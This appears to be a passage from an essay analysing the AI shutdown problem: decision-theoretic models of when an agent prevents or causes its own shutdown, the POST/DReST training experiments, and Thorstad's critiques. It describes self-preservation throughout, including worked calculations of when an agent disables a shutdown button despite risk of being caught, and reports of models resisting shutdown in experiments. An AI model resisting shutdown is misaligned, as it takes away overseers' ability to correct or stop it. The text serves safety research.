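An agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause a press. Thornley wants agents to do neither.

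The argument relies mainly on the third assumption. Preventing a press leads to the same two prospects as leaving the button alone, but makes the one the agent prefers more likely. Under the sixth assumption, the tampering involved doesn't count against preventing a press. The argument holds regardless of how strong the agent's preference is.

An agent that maximises the expected value of f(n) × m satisfies all six assumptions. With k = 0.9, after 50 steps at 10, its run is worth 99.48 if it stops and 100 if it continues forever. If the chance of a press is 50 per cent when the agent does nothing and 10 per cent when it interferes, interfering raises the expected value of the run from 99.74 to 99.95, so it interferes. It still interferes after 200 steps, when it has less than a ten-millionth of a unit to gain from running forever.

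The agent can also prevent shutdown at one step but cause it at the next. Suppose the agent with ten steps at 10 followed by steps at 9.5 can't stop by itself. It has one chance to influence the button, and if nobody presses it, the agent will run forever and its run will be worth 95. If that chance comes at step 41, its run so far is worth 94.94, so it prevents the press. If it comes at step 42, its run so far is worth 95.04, so it presses the button itself.

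If this agent could press the shutdown button at any time, it would protect itself until step 64, when the value of its run peaks, and then press the button. If it could stop without the button, it wouldn't need to press it, but it would still prevent a press before step 64, because having the option to stop later is better than having to stop now.

Thorstad doesn't share Thornley's objection to agents that cause their own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. But an agent doing an ordinary job would be a nuisance if it switched itself off because its work had fallen slightly below its past average.

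### When the size of the preference matters

If the agent gains little by continuing, a loss of step value from interfering might deter it, but only if the loss's effect on the mean doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. As we found earlier, a one-off loss has little effect on the mean of a long run, and an agent with an endless future will accept any finite one-off loss.

For example, resisting shutdown might permanently lower the quality of the agent's later steps. Suppose our agent with 50 steps at 10 faces a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press the button now, and will run forever if nobody does. It can remove the risk by diverting some effort from every later step to guarding the button. The risk reduces its expected value by a tenth of 0.515, or about 0.05. If guarding the button lowers the quality of every later step by c, it reduces the total value by 10c, so the agent will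 do it only if c is below about 0.005. A summing agent with a million steps ahead would give up as much as 1 unit per step, nearly two hundred times more.

The risk of failure does not necessarily deter an agent that has little to gain from continuing. Suppose the agent can try to disable the shutdown button, but will be shut down at once if somebody catches it. Leaving the button alone carries a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, so the agent will try to disable it if the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. This is true whether the agent has 0.5 or 50 million to gain from continuing, because the gain multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels.

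The size of the gain from avoiding shutdown affects the agent's choice only if getting caught is worse than shutdown. If the penalty is to run forever on duller work worth 9 per step, the agent stands to lose 10 by trying to avoid shutdown. After 50 steps, it will accept only about a 0.5 per cent risk of getting caught, and after 100 steps only about 0.003 per cent. A summing agent with a million steps ahead would try whenever it had any chance of success. The penalty deters the agent only if it can't switch itself off after getting caught. If it can, the worst outcome is again shutdown, and the size of the gain makes no difference.

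A designer could instead make the agent dislike tampering, so that the sixth assumption fails. This is easier if the reason to continue has a limit. If steps are worth between 0 and 12, then with k = 0.9 the value of a run is always between 0 and 120. A penalty of 120 on any run in which the agent tampers is therefore enough, whatever the agent's age and however long its future. For a summing agent with a million steps ahead, the penalty would have to be as high as 12 million.

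The designer must subtract the penalty from the run as a whole. If it were subtracted from the value of one step, a million-step run would dilute a penalty of 120 to about 0.001. The required penalty also grows with the ceiling of f. The geometric function needed a ceiling of 277,000 to keep good but slightly below-average steps worth taking after a million steps, and with that ceiling the penalty would have to exceed three million. According to Thorstad, Thornley argues that this kind of aversion would be difficult to train into an agent.

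### A price for discounting agents

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to calculate how large a loss an agent would accept to escape the risk of shutdown. In his model, the agent receives the same reward at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. People shut it down with probability p at each step unless it "confronts" them, which means accepting a one-off loss to remove the risk forever.

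Saklakov finds that if confrontation involves no loss of reward, the agent chooses it only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), where p is the risk per step. When p is 1 per cent, this threshold is about 0.91. He also calculates the most reward the agent would give up for confrontation, which is 48.75 steps' worth when γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, and 3.74 steps' worth when γ is 0.9 and p is 10 per cent.

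The threshold for γ arises only because, in Saklakov's formula, an agent that confronts people loses that step's reward even when the stated cost is zero. If the agent keeps the reward, the threshold disappears, and any agent that cares about its future at all will confront people at zero stated cost, as Thornley's theorem implies. The maximum costs still apply, but each rises by one step's reward.

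The preprint has other weaknesses. Its model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and two footnotes credit the same mathematical result to two different papers. Saklakov also labels one agent roughly indifferent, although confrontation would reduce what it could expect by a quarter. His model is useful here as a simple calculation, but we can't use it to estimate how likely real systems are to resist shutdown.

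With steps worth 10, γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, a discounting agent of any age in the corrected model would accept an immediate loss of at most 47.4 to remove the risk. A new number-dampened agent with k = 0.9 would also gain 47.4 from removing the risk, but after 50 steps it would gain only 0.24. The number-dampened agent has no such limit on the immediate loss it would accept.

### Agents with no preference about length

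Thornley's own proposal is to train the agent to have no preference between continuing and stopping. The agent would satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which means it would prefer one run to another only if both have the same length. It may prefer ten good steps to ten bad ones, but it has no preference between ten good steps and twenty.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. They also rely on the principle that a competent agent with no preference between X and Y won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Since resisting shutdown usually requires giving something up, they expect such an agent not to resist.

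They train agents with a reward called DReST, short for *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*. The agent plays the same small game 32 times in a row. For each coin it collects, it receives the coin's share of the largest total it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The reward function then multiplies this share by

λ^(a − e),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen that length, and e is how often it would have done so if it had spread its choices evenly.

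Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in all four games so far, two more times than in an even split. In the fifth game, the multiplier is 0.9², or 0.81, for another long run and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for a short one. Every game looks the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

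The games take place on small grids with walls and coins of different values. The agent moves one square at a time until shutdown, which it can delay by stepping on a button. In one grid, shutdown comes after two steps by default. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in that time, or it can press the button, which gives it one more step, and reach a coin worth 4. An ideal POST agent would press the button half the time and always collect the coin it could then reach.

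Cullen and colleagues measure *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. The table gives their results for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, each with DReST and with an ordinary reward.

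| Agent | Usefulness on training grids | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A Neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. The DReST agents also did better on new grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that random choice may keep agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

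The earlier study *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) tested the reward only on simpler agents, while the newer work also covers language models. A post about a revised version of the experiments, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 2,048 prompts, both models chose between long and short runs almost evenly and nearly always picked the better option of each length.

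The researchers then gave the models 500 new prompts with a kind of choice they had not trained on. A model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each possible run length. Its expected score would still rise, because longer runs scored higher. Before training, the average probability of this choice was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which it was the model's most likely choice fell from over half to less than 1 per cent for both models.

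A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, so probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are still far from the goal. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, though a neutral agent should be willing to influence it in that case. Part of what Llama learned may be to leave the shutdown time alone.

A POST agent might interfere with shutdown by chance when it gives up nothing by doing so, and the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent about influencing shutdown in such cases. A number-dampened agent, by contrast, would interfere every time it could do so without giving anything up.

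### Dampening among runs of equal length

A number-dampened rule makes no difference to the preferences of a POST agent that knows how long each run will be. When two runs have the same length n, the factor f(n) is the same for both, so dampening ranks them by their totals, as summing and averaging do. The three rules can disagree only about runs of different lengths, and a POST agent has no preferences between those.

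The choice of f matters again if the agent doesn't know how long it will run. Cullen and colleagues expect a POST agent in this position to maximise expected value while treating the probability of each run length as fixed, so it must weigh what it would achieve in a short run against what it would achieve in a long one.

Suppose a new agent is equally likely to have 10 or 100 steps. It can prepare for a short run, which adds 10 to its total if the run is short, or for a long run, which adds 50 if the run is long. A summing agent would prepare for the long run. With k = 0.9, each unit of step value is worth 0.65 in a run of 10 steps and 0.10 in a run of 100, so a number-dampened agent would prepare for the short run, with an expected gain of 3.26 rather than 2.50. DReST has a similar effect because it rewards the agent for its share of the coins available at each length. If the number of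 available coins is proportional to length, this is equivalent to averaging over steps.

A rule that weights steps by rank would change a POST agent's choices even when it knew how long it would run. Ten steps at 6 have a larger total than nine at 5 and one at 14, but geometrism with k = 0.9 prefers the second run, by 41.6 to 39.1, because its best step counts in full. If the one high-value step is worth 16 and comes last, the second run has the larger total, but a rule that discounts steps by time at the same rate prefers ten steps at 6, by 39.1 to 36.8. Both kinds of discounting therefore affect how the agent works as well as how long it wants to run.

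### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, though he doesn't dispute the proof. He gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. The dog prefers eating them to not eating them, but it prefers dropping them to disobeying. Similarly, an agent that would rather continue might still prefer to stop once asked.

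A request to shut down might change the agent's mind in two ways. It is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues, and it means that the agent would be disobeying a person if it interfered. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not regard interfering after a request as equivalent to interfering when nobody had asked, so Thornley's sixth assumption would fail.

The first of these effects is much stronger for an agent with little to gain. Suppose a request makes our agent with 50 steps at 10 think its remaining steps might all be worth −10, and it can't stop later if they are. An endless future at 10 brings the value of its run to 100, and one at −10 brings it to −100. Since stopping now gives 99.48, the agent should stop if the chance of the bad future is above about 0.26 per cent. A summing agent would need a chance of more than 50 per cent. So a dampened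 rule can make an agent easier to persuade to stop, provided the agent's step values reflect the harm people are worried about.

A lasting harm gives an agent with a limited reason to continue more reason to accept shutdown than a single disaster does. Suppose its future has a million steps, each worth 10, except that one might be worth −1 million. The agent would accept shutdown only if the chance of that disaster exceeded about 5 per cent. A summing agent would continue even if the disaster were certain, since the good steps would add almost 10 million.

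Thorstad says that defenders of Thornley's conclusion could assume that agents will ignore or badly misunderstand people's wishes, but they would need an argument for this. Thornley does argue that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what we want and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad says that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. If an agent gives some fixed weight to obeying requests, that weight can more easily outweigh the value of a longer run when that value is bounded.

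In experiments, asking models to accept shutdown has worked better on some than on others. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad takes this to show that requests should be clear and come with reasons. None of the models in Schlatter's study would have caused serious harm by continuing, so the study provides little evidence about cases where continuing would be dangerous.

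Thorstad also criticises an argument from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) that most goals an agent might learn would lead it to avoid shutdown. If an agent's learned rewards make shutdown the best option, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states produces an agent that avoids shutdown, as long as it cares enough about the future. When there are many such states, each set of rewards that makes shutdown the best option has many counterparts that lead the agent to avoid it.

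The argument assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake.

A number-dampened agent that couldn't stop later would often favour shutdown. After 50 time-steps worth 10 each, it would prefer an endless future to stopping only if the future steps averaged more than about 9.95. If its future was equally likely to be better or worse than its past, it would want to stop in nearly half of all cases.

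### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad's other objection is to POST itself. A longer run often lets the agent do more good, and an agent that chooses lengths at random gives this up. He considers a grid where the agent has two steps by default and gains three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins.

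If the short run offers 2 coins and the long one offers X, an agent that chooses at random collects on average (X − 2)/2 fewer coins than the best agent. As Thorstad says, there is no limit to this loss. But it is always less than half of what the best agent would collect. If there were a hundred possible lengths and the agent could finish its job only in the longest, a fully neutral agent would finish only 1 per cent of the time.

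Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They also say the case for POST requires only that the agent choose between lengths with some non-trivial degree of randomness. An agent could therefore press the button 90 per cent of the time and lose less than a tenth of the coins. But DReST gives agents an incentive to choose each length equally often, so a designer would have to weaken that incentive or change the reward.

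Cullen and colleagues also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents would be useful in the ordinary sense. Such agents would behave as if they were certain that they couldn't affect how long they ran, and would try to do as well as possible in whatever time they had. The argument is convincing when somebody else decides how long the agent runs, but less so when the job requires the agent to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery. Cullen and colleagues plan to test the claim but haven't yet.

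A variable-value rule limits how much value an agent gives to longer runs, but the agent can still delay its shutdown. In Thorstad's grid, suppose the short run has two steps worth 1 each. With k = 0.9, a new number-dampened agent presses the button if the five-step run has a total above 2.32, while a summing agent presses it if the total is above 2. The number-dampened agent therefore avoids nearly all of the loss that neutrality causes. But it always delays its shutdown when the longer run's total is even slightly above 2.32, which is what POST is meant to prevent.

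Dampening the agent's reason to continue is therefore more promising when the agent also has some other reason to accept shutdown, such as a fixed aversion to tampering or respect for requests, because it limits how strong that other reason has to be. Without such a reason, a weak motive to continue would lead the agent to interfere just as a strong one would, whenever it loses nothing by interfering.

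Neither approach stops an agent from creating other agents. One commenter on the post about the revised experiments concedes that POST gives no guarantee against this, but adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. Copies of a number-dampened agent would be less reassuring, because if each began its own count at zero, it would have as much to gain from continuing as the original did when it was new.

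### Training a model to value extra resources less

Researchers don't yet seem to have trained a model to value its own further steps less and less. In probably the closest experiment, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to place diminishing value on resources such as money. They build on a proposal by Thornley and William MacAskill. A misaligned agent that gained little from extra resources might accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of risking a rebellion that would probably fail.

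The target is a utility function for money,

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is in dollars. It rises towards a ceiling of zero. An agent with this function values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at about $38, so it takes a certain $40 instead. It isn't timid about good bets, since it prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements describing an agent with these preferences. They put a constitution in the instructions of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which didn't have those instructions, to respond as the first would. Training used 960 open-ended situations from areas such as personal finance and charity. The main test used choices between two options with stated probabilities, a format that didn't appear in training.

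The four trained models had 9 to 31 billion parameters. The two from Google's Gemma family learned to choose almost as the instructed copies did, while the two from the Qwen family improved much less on the main test. But on questions in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the main format. For the Gemma models, that direct training worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

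The training about resources had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. Some models became more inclined to preserve themselves and others less, so the results give no reason to expect this training to make a model accept shutdown.

The utility function has the same shape as Ng's dampening function. If every step is equally good, a number-dampened agent values additional steps exactly as an agent with this utility function values additional dollars. With k = 0.9, it values a coin flip between 100 more steps and none the same as about 6.6 certain steps. As with the dollars, this figure doesn't depend on how many steps the agent has already had, so an old agent would make the same choice as a new one.

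But applying the utility function to the *total* value of a run would not produce a variable-value view. The function always rises with the total, so when outcomes are certain, it ranks runs exactly as summing does. The agent would take fewer risks, but it would still give up almost 10 units for each further step worth 10, and it would prevent its shutdown whenever it could do so without losing any value.
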